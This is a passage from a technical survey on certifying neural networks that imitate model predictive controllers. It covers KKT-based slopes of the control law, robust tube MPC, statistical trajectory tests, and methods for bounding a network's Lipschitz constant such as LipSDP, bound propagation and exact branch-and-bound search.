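A nonlinear MPC has no finite list of affine pieces, but one can still compute the slope of its control law at most states. The calculation starts from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any optimal plan satisfies under mild assumptions. Under these conditions, the slope of the cost balances the slopes of the active constraints, each weighted by a non-negative multiplier that measures how much the cost would fall if the constraint were relaxed slightly.

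In the one-state example, for x above 1.25, the conditions are

10u + 2x + λ = 0 and x + u = 1,

where λ is the multiplier of the upper limit on the next state. Differentiating both with respect to x gives 10u′ + 2 + λ′ = 0 and 1 + u′ = 0. Hence u′ = −1, the slope found earlier, and λ′ = 8. In general this is a system of linear equations to solve at each state. Alsmeier and colleagues used it in 2025 to train networks to match the slope of the MPC as well as its inputs.

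The calculation works if the equations have exactly one solution and the same constraints stay active at nearby states. In the drone paper, Alsmeier and colleagues use three standard conditions that ensure this. If all three hold at a state, the law is differentiable and has a finite Lipschitz constant on some neighbourhood of that state.

The first condition is that the gradients of the active constraints with respect to the planned inputs are linearly independent. Suppose a vehicle always chooses the highest speed v from which it can stop within the remaining distance d, and that this requires v² ≤ d. The control law is then v = √d. At d = 0 the only permitted speed is zero, where the constraint's gradient, 2v, vanishes. As in the earlier square-root example, the slope of the law grows without bound near d = 0, so no Lipschitz constant holds over the whole range. For MPC with a linear model,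 dependent constraints do not cause this problem, because an independent subset of them already determines each gain.

Strict complementarity, the second condition, requires every active constraint to have a positive multiplier, so that it restricts the plan rather than just touching it. In the one-state example, λ = 8x − 10, so the condition fails at x = 1.25, where λ is zero. The slope of the control law jumps there from −0.2 to −1, but the law is continuous, so the larger gain is a valid Lipschitz constant on both sides.

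The second-order condition requires the cost (strictly, the cost plus the weighted constraints) to curve upwards in every direction the plan can move along the active constraints. If the cost is flat in some direction, many plans are equally good, and a tiny change in the state can switch the best plan to a distant one. An extreme case is minimizing x·u for u between −1 and 1. The best input is 1 when x is negative and −1 when x is positive, and all inputs are equally good at x = 0.

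Alsmeier and colleagues argue that designers can usually ensure independence through their choice of constraints, and that strict complementarity normally fails only on thin sets, such as curves in a plane. They find the second-order condition harder to ensure, but allow it to fail on thin sets too. If random disturbances with a continuous distribution act on the plant, the state almost surely never lands on such a set, so a local constant exists at every state the system visits. These constants may still have no common upper bound, as the braking vehicle shows, and a designer needs one to fix the sample spacing in advance.

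### A baseline that jumps

All three conditions concern small changes to a single plan, so even if they hold everywhere, the control law can still jump where the MPC switches between two plans. Suppose a robot is driving towards a pole. When it is left of the centre line, the optimal plan steers 10° to the left, and when it is right of the line, 10° to the right. On the line, the two plans have the same objective value. Each plan changes smoothly with the robot's position, but the MPC applies the better one, so the steering angle jumps by 20° at the line. Two positions on opposite sides of the line can be arbitrarily close while their steering angles differ by about 20°, so L₀ is infinite on any set that contains part of the line in its interior.

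A network with a continuous output cannot reproduce this jump. Let v be its steering angle at a point on the line, with right positive. The deviation is close to |v + 10| just left of that point and close to |v − 10| just right of it. These sum to at least 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. In general, the supremum of a continuous policy's deviation over any neighborhood of a jump is at least half the size of the jump. The policy with the smallest worst-case deviation has v = 0, which steers the robot straight into the pole.

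A steeper network can only narrow the band where this happens. Let J be the size of the jump, and let L₀ now be the constant of the baseline on either side of it. If the deviation is at most ε at both edges of a band of width w around the jump, the network's output must change by at least J − 2ε − L₀w across the band. It can change by at most L_πw, so

w ≥ (J − 2ε)/(L_π + L₀).

With a tolerance of 2° and constants that add up to 100° per metre, the band is at least 16 cm wide.

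The sampled-set bound reveals the problem if every state has a sample within δ on its own side of the jump, as the drone paper requires. Then there are two samples on opposite sides, at most 2δ apart, where the baseline's control inputs differ by at least J − 2L₀δ. The network's outputs differ by at most 2L_πδ, so the sample error ε_D is at least J/2 − (L_π + L₀)δ. Adding the term for the gaps gives an ε of at least J/2. The designer would see training fail to reach the required sample error instead of getting a false certificate, but this warning depends on having samples on both sides of the jump.

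Where the optimal plan is not unique, Alsmeier and colleagues consistently follow one branch of solutions as the state varies, even if another plan has a lower objective value. For example, a robot that always passes on the left has a continuous control law as long as it can pass there. A solver that starts afresh at each sampled state may return a solution from either branch, so the training data must come from the chosen branch.

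### Estimated and guaranteed constants

By definition, the ratio ‖π₀(x) − π₀(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ is at most L₀ for any two distinct states, so the largest ratio in any sample is a lower bound on L₀. Finite differences between nearby states and slopes computed from the KKT conditions at sampled states also give lower bounds. A deviation bound needs an upper bound on L₀, so a certificate that uses one of these values holds only if the baseline control law is nowhere steeper than that value.

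Papers do not always distinguish estimates of the Lipschitz constant from guaranteed upper bounds. The procedure in the drone paper requires an upper bound on L₀ but suggests computing it with finite differences or power iteration, an iterative method for finding the norm of a slope matrix. The paper's constants for the drone and a chemical reactor come from such calculations. *Suboptimal MPC with a Computation Governor* (2024) suggests obtaining its constants from either sampling or the explicit law, although only the explicit law can give a guaranteed value.

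Sampling can miss a steep region when there are several states. With four states, a region that spans a tenth of the set's width in each direction fills one ten-thousandth of the set's volume, and there is a 37% chance that 10,000 random samples all miss it. Missing a thin region has little effect on the deviation bound, because crossing a steep strip of width w adds at most w times the amount by which the estimate is too low. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor also helps, but the samples do not show how large the factor must be, and for the braking vehicle no factor is large enough.

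*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) offers a statistical correction. The paper developed the method for the error of a learned plant model, but it works on any function that can be sampled. The method draws many random pairs of states, records the largest ratio of output change to input change, and repeats this to collect a set of maxima. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and takes the distribution's finite upper end as the estimate of the constant. Finally, it adds a margin for the uncertainty of the fit, so that the result exceeds the true constant with a desired probability, such as 95%. The paper's planner needs three constants, so at 95% each, the overall guarantee holds with a probability of about 86%.

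The correction requires independent samples and a fit that passes a statistical test. A jump in the control law should make the fit fail, because pairs on opposite sides of the jump can have arbitrarily large ratios. Knuth and colleagues note that the stated probability is exact only as the number of pairs behind each maximum goes to infinity. With finitely many pairs, it is possible that none falls in a small steep region. The maxima then describe only the rest of the control law, and the fit can pass the test with a constant that is too low.

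## 2018: Treating the learned controller's error as a disturbance

The Lipschitz constants of the two controllers give a deviation bound ε, but they do not show whether the plant can tolerate an error that large. Parisini and Zoppoli could not compute the tolerance, and the Torino group's guarantee on the state limits did not hold from the start. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) reversed the order in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. They first chose a tolerance, then designed an MPC that stays safe under any input error up to that size, and finally trained a network to imitate it.

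The argument itself is short. Wherever the deviation is at most ε,

π(x) = π₀(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Running the plant with the learned policy is therefore the same as running it with the baseline and adding a disturbance d of at most ε to each input. A robust MPC is one that withstands bounded disturbances. Its safety proof covers every sequence of disturbances within the bound, including the network's errors, so it also applies to the network. In the 2018 paper, the state and input limits therefore hold from the first step, and the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target. The size of the neighbourhood depends on ε.

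The argument is not specific to neural networks, and Alsmeier and colleagues list later work that applies it to Gaussian processes and kernel interpolation, two other ways of fitting a function to samples.

Designing the baseline MPC to tolerate this error makes it more cautious. In a student thesis with the same title as the paper, Hertneck (2018) notes that a small tolerance makes the network harder to train, while a large one shrinks the set of states from which the MPC can find a plan. Changing the tolerance ε later is also awkward because it requires a new MPC and new training data.

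### From an input error to a tube

The effect of an input error depends on two Lipschitz constants of the plant dynamics f, L_{f,u} with respect to the input and L_{f,x} with respect to the state, both on the region where the limits hold. An input error of ε moves the next state by at most L_{f,u}ε. After that, if two states receive the same input, the distance between them is multiplied by at most L_{f,x} at each step.

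Suppose an MPC has planned inputs v(0), v(1), … and predicts the states z(0), z(1), … from them. Let x(n) be the states that result if each applied input is wrong by some e(n) of size at most ε. Adding and subtracting f(x(n), v(n)) gives

x(n+1) − z(n+1) = [f(x(n), v(n) + e(n)) − f(x(n), v(n))] + [f(x(n), v(n)) − f(z(n), v(n))].

The first bracket is at most L_{f,u}ε and the second at most L_{f,x}‖x(n) − z(n)‖. Both sequences start from the same state, so after n steps they are at most

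r(n) = L_{f,u}ε (1 + L_{f,x} + … + L_{f,x}ⁿ⁻¹) = L_{f,u}ε (L_{f,x}ⁿ − 1)/(L_{f,x} − 1)

apart. The balls of radius r(n) around the planned states form an open-loop tube, so called because the planned inputs do not react to the errors. If L_{f,x} is below 1, the radius never exceeds L_{f,u}ε/(1 − L_{f,x}). If it equals 1, the radius is nL_{f,u}ε, and above 1 the radius grows exponentially.

For the drone, Alsmeier and colleagues use L_{f,u} = 0.05, L_{f,x} = 1.05 and ε = 3 N, and allow for a further disturbance of 0.001 per step. The radius is 0.151 after one step and 9.41 after 29 steps.

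This bound is loose. Without drag, a constant thrust error of 3 N over 29 steps shifts the altitude by 3.0 m and the speed by 4.4 m/s, and no other sequence of errors up to 3 N shifts either by more. Part of the gap comes from a small overestimate of L_{f,x}, which matters because the formula raises L_{f,x} to the 29th power. The Euclidean constant of the drone's dynamics is about 1.025, which would give a radius of about 6.4 instead of 9.41.

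### Tightening the limits

A robust MPC plans within narrower limits than the real ones. A state planned n steps ahead must stay at least r(n) inside the state limits, and every planned input at least ε inside the input limits. The drone's MPC may therefore plan only thrusts from −27 to 27 N, which leaves 3 N on either side for the network's error.

The present altitude may be anywhere from −20 to 40 m, but an altitude planned 29 steps ahead must lie between −10.6 and 30.6 m. The speed limits shrink from ±25 to ±15.6 m/s. At 37 steps ahead, the upper altitude limit would fall below the target of 25 m, so the drone could not plan to be at its target. Alsmeier and colleagues describe their 30-step horizon as a compromise between looking further ahead and keeping the limits wide.

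Hertneck and colleagues needed a horizon of 180 steps, over which a factor of 1.05 per step multiplies a mismatch by about 6,500. They report that an earlier method that tightened the limits using Lipschitz constants would have allowed an input error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ in their example, which no training could achieve. Their own MPC relies on the existence of a feedback law that would correct mismatches along the plan, so the tightening levels off and the limits never shrink below 51.7% of their initial size. Section 7 covers tubes of this kind.

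### Proving that the state stays where ε holds

A deviation bound holds only on the set where it was established. If the learned policy drives the state out of that set, its error could be any size.

The scalar controllers from the first section illustrate the danger. Let the plant be x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.2u, where x⁺ is the next state. The baseline u = −2x gives x⁺ = 0.7x, so every state converges to zero. The learned policy u = −2.2 tanh x never exceeds 2.2 in magnitude, so from x = 5 the state moves to about 5.06 and then further from zero at every step. The baseline would move it from 5 to 3.5.

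Between −1 and 1, the sampled-set bound gave ε = 0.482. For any state in this interval, the next state under the learned policy is 0.7x + 0.2d with |d| ≤ 0.482, so its magnitude is at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.482 = 0.7964.

The interval [−1, 1] therefore maps into [−0.797, 0.797]. The new state is still in [−1, 1], so the bound on d and the same calculation apply at the next step. By induction, a state that starts in [−1, 1] never leaves it, so [−1, 1] is an invariant set. Under the learned policy, the state's true range after one step is [−0.765, 0.765].

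The calculation works for any ε up to 1.5, because 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1. The bound of 1.08, which comes from agreement at a single state and the constant L_e, would therefore have been small enough, but the bound of 4.2 from the summed constants would have been too large.

The open-loop tube is far less favourable for the same plant. With L_{f,x} = 1.1 and L_{f,u} = 0.2, its radius after ten steps is

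0.2 × 0.482 × (1.1¹⁰ − 1)/0.1 = 1.54,

more than the distance from the centre of the interval to its ends. From the eighth step on, no state would satisfy the tightened limits. The tube assumes that the inputs are fixed ten steps in advance, so the unstable plant amplifies every mismatch by 10% per step. In the one-step check, the baseline responds to the state actually reached. The Torino group's exponential bound is looser still. It uses the factor 1.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.5, as if the baseline's response always added to the mismatch, and gives 10.9 after ten steps.

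An MPC has no simple formula to insert into such a check. The proof instead uses its feasible set, which contains the states from which it can find a plan within the tightened limits. Suppose the present state is feasible. The network's input is within ε of the first planned input, so it respects the real input limits, and the next state is within L_{f,u}ε of the planned one. Now apply the rest of the old plan from the state actually reached. After n more steps, the mismatch has grown to at most L_{f,x}ⁿL_{f,u}ε. The old plan left a margin of r(n+1) at that point, so the remaining margin is at least

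r(n+1) − L_{f,x}ⁿL_{f,u}ε = r(n).

This is exactly the margin that the MPC requires n steps ahead, so the old plan still meets the tightened limits.

The old plan is now one step too short, so a backup controller supplies the missing input. The MPC requires every plan to end in a terminal set near the target, and the backup controller can bring any state from a somewhat larger set into the terminal set in one step. If ε is small enough that the accumulated mismatch does not move the end of the old plan out of the larger set, the extended plan is valid. The next state is then also feasible, and the same argument applies at each later step.

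The induction is not circular, because it uses ε only at states already shown to be feasible, but the deviation bound must hold over the whole feasible set. The induction also does not guarantee that the system stays inside the tube around its first plan, because the MPC makes a new, possibly quite different plan at every step and the learned policy imitates that one. The tube only ensures that a valid plan always remains.

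### Checking the error on sampled trajectories

Hertneck and colleagues tested their method in simulation on a stirred-tank chemical reactor. Its two states are a concentration and a temperature, both of which must stay within 0.2 of an unstable operating point. The input is a coolant flow between 0 and 2, and they set the error limit at 0.0051, about 0.25% of that range. They trained a network with hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 neurons on 1.6 million control inputs computed by the robust MPC.

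They simulated the reactor from random feasible states and compared the network with the MPC at each step until the reactor reached the terminal set. A trajectory passed if the network's error never exceeded the limit of 0.0051. Of 34,980 trajectories, 99.87% passed. They did not prove that the error stayed below the limit at every state.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this observed share, μ̃, is likely to be from the true probability μ that a random trajectory passes. For p independent trajectories and any margin t,

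probability that |μ̃ − μ| ≥ t is at most 2 exp(−2pt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives t = √(ln 200 / (2p)), which is 0.0087 for 34,980 trajectories. With 99% confidence, the true probability is therefore at least 0.9987 − 0.0087 = 0.99. Sampling, training and validation took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The finished network computed each control input in 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for the MPC.

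The test has to use whole trajectories because a single excessive error breaks the induction and successive states of a trajectory are not independent samples. If 99% of states passed and failures were independent, only 37% of 100-step trajectories would pass at every step.

The inequality also assumes that the number of trajectories is fixed in advance. The published procedure instead adds trajectories until the test passes, and retrains the network if it never does, which gives an inadequate network more opportunities to pass by chance. This probably makes little difference here, because only about 45 trajectories failed, and an exact binomial calculation from the same counts gives a pass probability of about 99.8% at the same confidence, well above the required 99%.

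### What a statistical guarantee leaves out

A bound that holds at every state covers any starting point, but the statistical result allows up to 1% of random starts to fall outside the guarantee and does not identify which ones. These starts may lie close together, and a reactor that often starts in that region could fail the error test nearly every time. Hertneck's thesis states that the starting states in the test must follow the same distribution as those in later use, which requires knowing that distribution. The result also does not cover a disturbance that pushes the reactor into states the simulated trajectories never visited.

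The random sample may also be misleading, even if it is drawn from the right distribution. The test's confidence level allows a 1% chance of this.

Under Hoeffding's inequality, the number of trajectories needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed failure rate. Even if every trajectory passes, showing a probability of 99% at 99% confidence takes about 26,500 trajectories, and showing 99.9% takes 2.65 million. At 99.9%, a plant that starts a thousand times a day could still have one start a day outside the guarantee.

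The sampling test does have the advantage of needing neither L_π nor L₀, and unlike the size of a covering set of samples, the number of trajectories does not depend on the number of states. A trajectory that fails the test may still be safe, because meeting the tolerance is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Alsmeier and colleagues replace the test with a deterministic condition on the training data, which section 9 covers.

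### A robot arm and a less strict test

Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, took the method to a real KUKA robot arm. They changed the test to measure the error's effect on the next state instead of the input error itself. If the robust MPC tolerates a state disturbance of size w, and differences between the model and the real arm account for at most w_model, the network passes at x if

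size of f(x, π(x)) − f(x, π₀(x)) ≤ w − w_model.

The size here is a weighted norm matched to the MPC's tube. The new test is less strict because the original test uses L_{f,u}, the sensitivity to input errors at the most sensitive state, for every state. In the reactor, coolant has more effect at higher temperatures. With the published parameters, a unit of input changes the next temperature by 0.0055 at the top of the permitted range but only by 0.0008 at the bottom, so the original test overstates the effect of an input error at the bottom by a factor of almost seven.

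Nubert's master's thesis, *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control with Guarantees* (2019), compared the two tests on this reactor using a newly trained network. Of 42,518 trajectories, 58.3% passed the original test and 100% passed the new one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of passing the new test is at least 99.2%, with 99% confidence.

The arm was much harder because the MPC's input depended on eleven numbers: the angles and speeds of four joints and the three coordinates of the target position. Nubert calculated that a grid of 12 million samples would allow only 4.4 values for each number. The group instead trained a network with about 5 million parameters on roughly 50 million samples, some random and some from simulated trajectories. To make the task easier, they dropped the obstacles and kept only the constraint that stops the arm from hitting itself.

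The network computed an input in 1 millisecond, about 200 times faster than the MPC. With the network, the arm could respond to a new target within 40 milliseconds, compared with 400 to 800 milliseconds with the MPC. The group observed no failures in the reported experiments, although the inputs sometimes exceeded their limits. They attributed these violations mainly to measurement noise amplified by a fast feedback loop that ran alongside the network.

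The network met the new criterion at only about 90% of the sampled points. If failures were independent, about 7% of one-second trajectories (25 steps) would meet it at every step. Real failures probably cluster, so the true share may be higher. The group claimed no statistical guarantee and left that to future work. Nubert's thesis reports that the network performed well at the start of a movement and poorly near the end. In most of the randomly drawn training samples, the arm was far from its target, where the MPC often applies the largest permitted input. The training data therefore contained few examples of the fine corrections needed close to the target.

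Nubert and colleagues estimated the allowance for model error. For the slower controller that ran the MPC directly, they observed mismatches of up to 0.06 on the arm and designed for 0.1. The size of the added margin is a matter of judgement, as it is with sampled Lipschitz constants. They validated the network in a deterministic simulator so that independent random starts and targets would produce independent trajectories.

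### Testing the outcome directly

Hertneck's thesis already mentions that the same inequality could test stability or constraint satisfaction directly, without comparing the network with the MPC. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (Karg, Alamo and Lucia, 2019) developed a method for such performance indicators, for example the largest constraint violation along a trajectory. The method handles a finite family of candidate controllers, such as versions that keep different safety margins from the constraints. It can use a generalized maximum, which sets aside a few of the worst results, instead of the largest value in the sample, so that those few trajectories do not decide the outcome.

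The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes further methods based on Hoeffding's inequality. In one, engineers train networks on more and more sample trajectories until both the performance and the statistical guarantee are satisfactory.

Direct tests of the outcome avoid rejecting a network that differs from the MPC but is still safe. However, they support only claims about trajectories drawn from the same distribution as those tested. By contrast, if the deviation is below the tolerance throughout the feasible set, induction proves safety for every trajectory that starts there.

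## 2018 to 2026: Computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural policy over a region

To prove that the deviation stays below the tolerance throughout the feasible set, a designer also has to cover the states between the samples, which the sampled-set bound does using L_π. In one respect L_π is easier to find than L₀, because a network is a formula with known weights. Multiplying a few matrix norms quickly gives a valid constant, but it is often too large to be useful. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, a result that Luo and colleagues trace to Virmaux and Scaman (2018), so most later work looks for bounds between these two values.

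### The product of the layer norms

A feed-forward network alternates affine layers, which multiply by a weight matrix and add a bias, with activation functions, which act on each number separately. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants. In the Euclidean norm, the constant of an affine layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU and tanh have constant 1, so for networks that use them, L_π is at most the product of the layers' largest singular values. Software usually computes these values by power iteration, which approaches them from below, so a strict bound needs a small added margin.

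A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows how loose the product can be:

π(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1).

The network's output is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 after that. The global Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, and the local constant on [2, 3] is 0. The weights into the two neurons are 1 and 1, and the weights out are 1 and −1, so each layer has norm √2 and the product of the norms is 2.

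*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) explains where the slack comes from. The product uses only the fact that ReLU never increases distances. An activation function with slope −1 also has this property, and if one neuron had slope 1 and the other −1, the network's slope would be 2. ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1, so the network's slope, which is the difference of two such numbers, cannot exceed 1.

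Norm products also overestimate the Lipschitz constants of trained networks. In *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) trained small ReLU networks from 20 random starts to reproduce the absolute value function, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The networks' exact constants averaged 1.15, while their norm products averaged 3.12.

### Limiting all the slopes together

The semidefinite method LipSDP, from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), uses the slope limits that the norm product ignores. Between any two network inputs, let a neuron's input change by Δv and its output by Δz. A slope between 0 and 1 means that Δz lies between 0 and Δv, which is the same as

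Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

In the example, both neurons' inputs change by Δx, and the network's output changes by Δy = Δz₁ − Δz₂. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

Δx² − Δy² = (Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)² + 2Δz₁(Δx − Δz₁) + 2Δz₂(Δx − Δz₂).

The first term on the right is a square, and the slope limits make the other two non-negative. Therefore |Δy| ≤ |Δx|, which means 1 is a Lipschitz constant.

LipSDP automates the search for such proofs. Each neuron contributes one inequality with a non-negative multiplier (2 for both neurons above). The solver looks for the smallest L such that L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖², minus the weighted inequalities, is never negative. This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a certain matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Any multipliers that satisfy this condition prove that L is an upper bound, even if they are not optimal. Solvers work with finite precision, so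 a careful user checks the condition afterwards.

The 2019 paper also offered a tighter variant that linked pairs of neurons, and this variant is wrong. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample. For two neurons with the same activation function, the variant assumes that

(Δz₁ − Δz₂)[(Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)] ≥ 0.

In the example network, Δv₁ always equals Δv₂, so the inequality becomes −(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² ≥ 0. This can hold only if the output never changes, so the variant would certify a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a function that rises from 0 to 1.

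The faulty variant is still in use. Splittgerber ran it from the original software and got 1.30 for a network whose exact constant is 1.74, and 5,895 for another whose exact constant is 10,802. LipSDP gave a valid bound of 1.84 for the smaller network when run with a separate multiplier for each neuron and no links. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids the error by using only separate multipliers. It is worth checking which variant produced a LipSDP constant before using it in a safety argument.

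LipSDP's running time grows quickly with depth. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) report that the valid variant took 28 seconds on a network with 10 layers of 60 neurons and 417 seconds on one with 25 such layers. They describe the growth as exponential, though between these two sizes the time rises roughly with the cube of the depth. Running time is seldom a problem for the small networks common in control. A greater drawback is that LipSDP in this form ignores the region. It lets every slope range from 0 to 1, so its bound for the example is 1 even on [2, 3].

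### Finding neurons that cannot switch

Bound propagation uses the region to bound each neuron's input. If x lies between 2 and 3, the first neuron's input lies between 2 and 3 and the second's between 1 and 2. Both inputs stay positive, so both neurons stay active and the network is affine on this interval. Its slope is 1 − 1 = 0, so the exact local Lipschitz constant is 0.

In a larger network, the same calculation passes an interval for each neuron from layer to layer. Fast-Lip, a 2018 method that Luo and colleagues describe, sorts ReLU neurons into always on (slope 1), always off (slope 0) and undecided (slope anywhere from 0 to 1). With one hidden layer, each neuron adds to the network's slope its own slope times the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. The network's slope is therefore largest when every undecided neuron with a positive product is on and every one with a negative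 product is off, and smallest in the opposite case. In the example on [−1, 2], both neurons are undecided and their products are 1 and −1, so the slope lies between −1 and 1.

The result is a true upper bound and takes little more computation than a few evaluations of the network. But intervals discard the relations between neurons. For example, if x is between 0 and 1 and two neurons both equal x, their difference is 0, but interval arithmetic places it between −1 and 1. Such errors build up over the layers, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval methods often give vacuous bounds on large domains. Splittgerber tried a more careful version, which keeps linear relations where it can, on the whole input space of a network with an exact constant of 4.23. It gave a bound of 25.3, while the norm product gave 6.1.

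Cutting the region into smaller boxes helps tighten the bound, because fewer neurons are undecided in each box. If the boxes cover a convex set, the largest of their constants is valid for the whole set. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports that bound propagation with this kind of refinement comes close to the tightness of exact methods and scales to larger networks. However, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of states. Halving every side of a box produces 4 boxes if the system has two states and 1,024 if it has ten.

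The slopes of smooth activation functions such as tanh change gradually rather than at switching points. If H bounds the policy's second derivatives, the slope anywhere within r of a state c is at most the slope at c plus Hr. For the policy −2.2 tanh x from the first section, H is 1.69 and the slope at 0.5 is 1.73 in magnitude, so the Lipschitz constant within 0.1 of that state is at most 1.90. The true value there is 1.88, and the global constant is 2.2.

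### Semidefinite bounds for a small region

ECLipsE-Gen-Local combines the two ideas. The region is a ball around a chosen input, and the method works through the network one layer at a time:

1. It bounds how fast each neuron's input can change with the network's input.
2. It multiplies this bound by the radius of the ball, which gives an interval around the neuron's value at the centre.
3. It finds the smallest and largest slope of the activation function on that interval.
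4. It solves a small semidefinite program for this layer's multipliers and passes a matrix that summarises the result to the next layer.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that the result is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant over the ball. Each program involves only neighbouring layers, so computation grows linearly with depth. On a laptop, the method took 36 seconds for a network with 25 layers of 60 neurons, compared with 417 seconds for LipSDP, and 24 minutes for one with 70 layers of 120 neurons. A faster version replaces the programs with formulas and handled the largest network in 3.4 seconds, but its bound was about 6,000 times as large.

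They also measured how the bound shrinks as the region shrinks, using networks with random weights, five inputs and 128 neurons per layer. The slope at the centre of the ball is a lower bound on the local constant, so the computed bound can't be tightened below that slope.

| Region | 5 layers | 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole space, norm product | 67 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Radius 5 | 12.2 | 1.8 × 10⁶ |
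| Radius 1 | 9.2 | 9.4 × 10⁵ |
| Radius 1/5 | 1.6 | 8.5 × 10⁴ |
| Radius 1/25 | 0.95 | 0.0090 |
| Radius 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.0021 |
| Slope at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 |

The bound for the deeper network falls by a factor of about ten million when the radius shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25, probably because most neurons can no longer switch in the smaller ball. Layers in which no neuron can switch merge into a single matrix, whose norm can be far smaller than the product of the separate norms. For a ball of radius 1, a constant of 9.4 × 10⁵ would be useless in a deviation bound, so a policy that needs a certificate should have few layers.

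Random weights may exaggerate the benefit. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers, trained to have small slopes, Xu and Sivaranjani used the constants to certify how far an image can change without changing the predicted digit. The certified distances were, on average, 6.14 times as large with the local constants as with the norm product.

Choosing the multipliers layer by layer can also loosen the bound. For one network of 15 layers with 60 neurons each, the local bound on a ball of radius 1 was 28.3, while LipSDP's global bound was 16.2. Both are valid on the ball, so a designer can use the smaller one.

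For a deviation bound, the natural regions are balls around the samples, with radius equal to the covering radius δ. The drone example needed δ ≈ 0.022, small enough for local constants to be close to the true slopes. But a square grid with that covering radius over the drone's permitted altitudes and speeds has about three million points. Analysing one ball takes 6 seconds for a network with 5 layers of 60 neurons, so analysing them all would take about 200 days on one laptop. It is faster to analyse larger regions that each contain many samples, and to subdivide only those where the bound is too high.

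### Searching the linear pieces

Like the explicit MPC law, a ReLU network consists of affine pieces. Its exact Lipschitz constant on a convex region is the largest gain among the pieces that overlap the region. Exact methods search for that gain without checking every piece. Jordan and Dimakis used mixed-integer programming for the maximum and sum norms. ExLipBaB uses branch and bound, and also works for the Euclidean norm and for any piecewise linear activation function.

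The algorithm first uses bound propagation to find the undecided neurons and an upper bound for the whole region. It then splits the region in two where one undecided neuron switches, and bounds each part again. On a part with no undecided neurons, the policy is affine, so its gain there is exact and is also a lower bound for the whole region. The algorithm discards any part whose upper bound is below the best lower bound, and always continues with the part that has the largest upper bound.

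In the example on [−1, 2], splitting at x = 0, where the first neuron switches, gives a flat piece and a piece with a bound of 1. Splitting the second piece at x = 1 gives a piece with slope 1 and another flat piece. The lower and upper bounds are now both 1, so the search ends.

In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If a user stops the search early, however, the current upper bound is still valid. Splittgerber compared the methods on small networks trained on standard data sets, with these results for the whole input space:

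| Layer sizes and activation | Norm product | LipSDP | Exact | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 16, 16, 1, ReLU | 14.3 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 21 s |
| 9, 16, 16, 1, MaxMin | 10.4 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 6 min |
| 11, 12, 12, 1, ReLU | 5.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 37 s |
| 11, 24, 24, 1, MaxMin | 6.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 6 min |
| 13, 20, 16, 8, 3, ReLU | 30,848 | no valid result | 10,802 | 11 h |

MaxMin is an activation function that takes neurons in pairs and returns the larger and the smaller value of each pair. LipSDP gave a valid number in four cases. In three of them it was within about 11% of the exact constant, and in the fourth it was almost twice the exact constant. Run time is hard to predict from the size of the network. The computation for a ReLU network with layer sizes 11, 24, 24 and 1 had not finished after 12 hours.

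Computing the constant is also much faster over a smaller region. For the MaxMin network with 24 neurons per layer, the exact global constant was 4.23 and took six minutes to compute. With every input between −0.1 and 0.1, the constant was 3.32 and took 5.1 seconds. Widening the range to ±0.4 raised these to 4.12 and 136 seconds, and at ±1 the result was the same as for the whole space. The constant was only about a fifth lower in the smallest box than globally, so here the region affected the computing time more than the bound.

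Exact search should work better on policies with few state variables than on these data sets. A hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons divides the input space into at most 1,276 pieces when there are two inputs, but the limit rises to about 51 billion with 11 inputs. Extra layers subdivide the pieces further, so the search can still be slow for a deep policy with few inputs.

### Why sampled gradients are not certificates

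CLEVER, another method from 2018, estimates the local constant without analyzing the layers. It computes the network's gradient at random points in the region and fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest gradient norms. Knuth and colleagues later used the same kind of fit for pairs of states.

The estimate has the same weakness as theirs: it can be too low if the samples miss a steep region. Consider the steeper network

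relu(100x) − relu(100x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.01 and is flat elsewhere. The ramp covers 0.5% of the interval [−1, 1]. There is a 61% chance that 100 random points all miss it, and then every sampled gradient is zero, although the true constant is 100. Bound propagation finds 100 immediately, because it reads the weights instead of the outputs.

Sampled gradients are still useful for judging a certified bound. If the largest sampled gradient is close to the certified bound, a better method can't tighten it much.

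### Training under a limit

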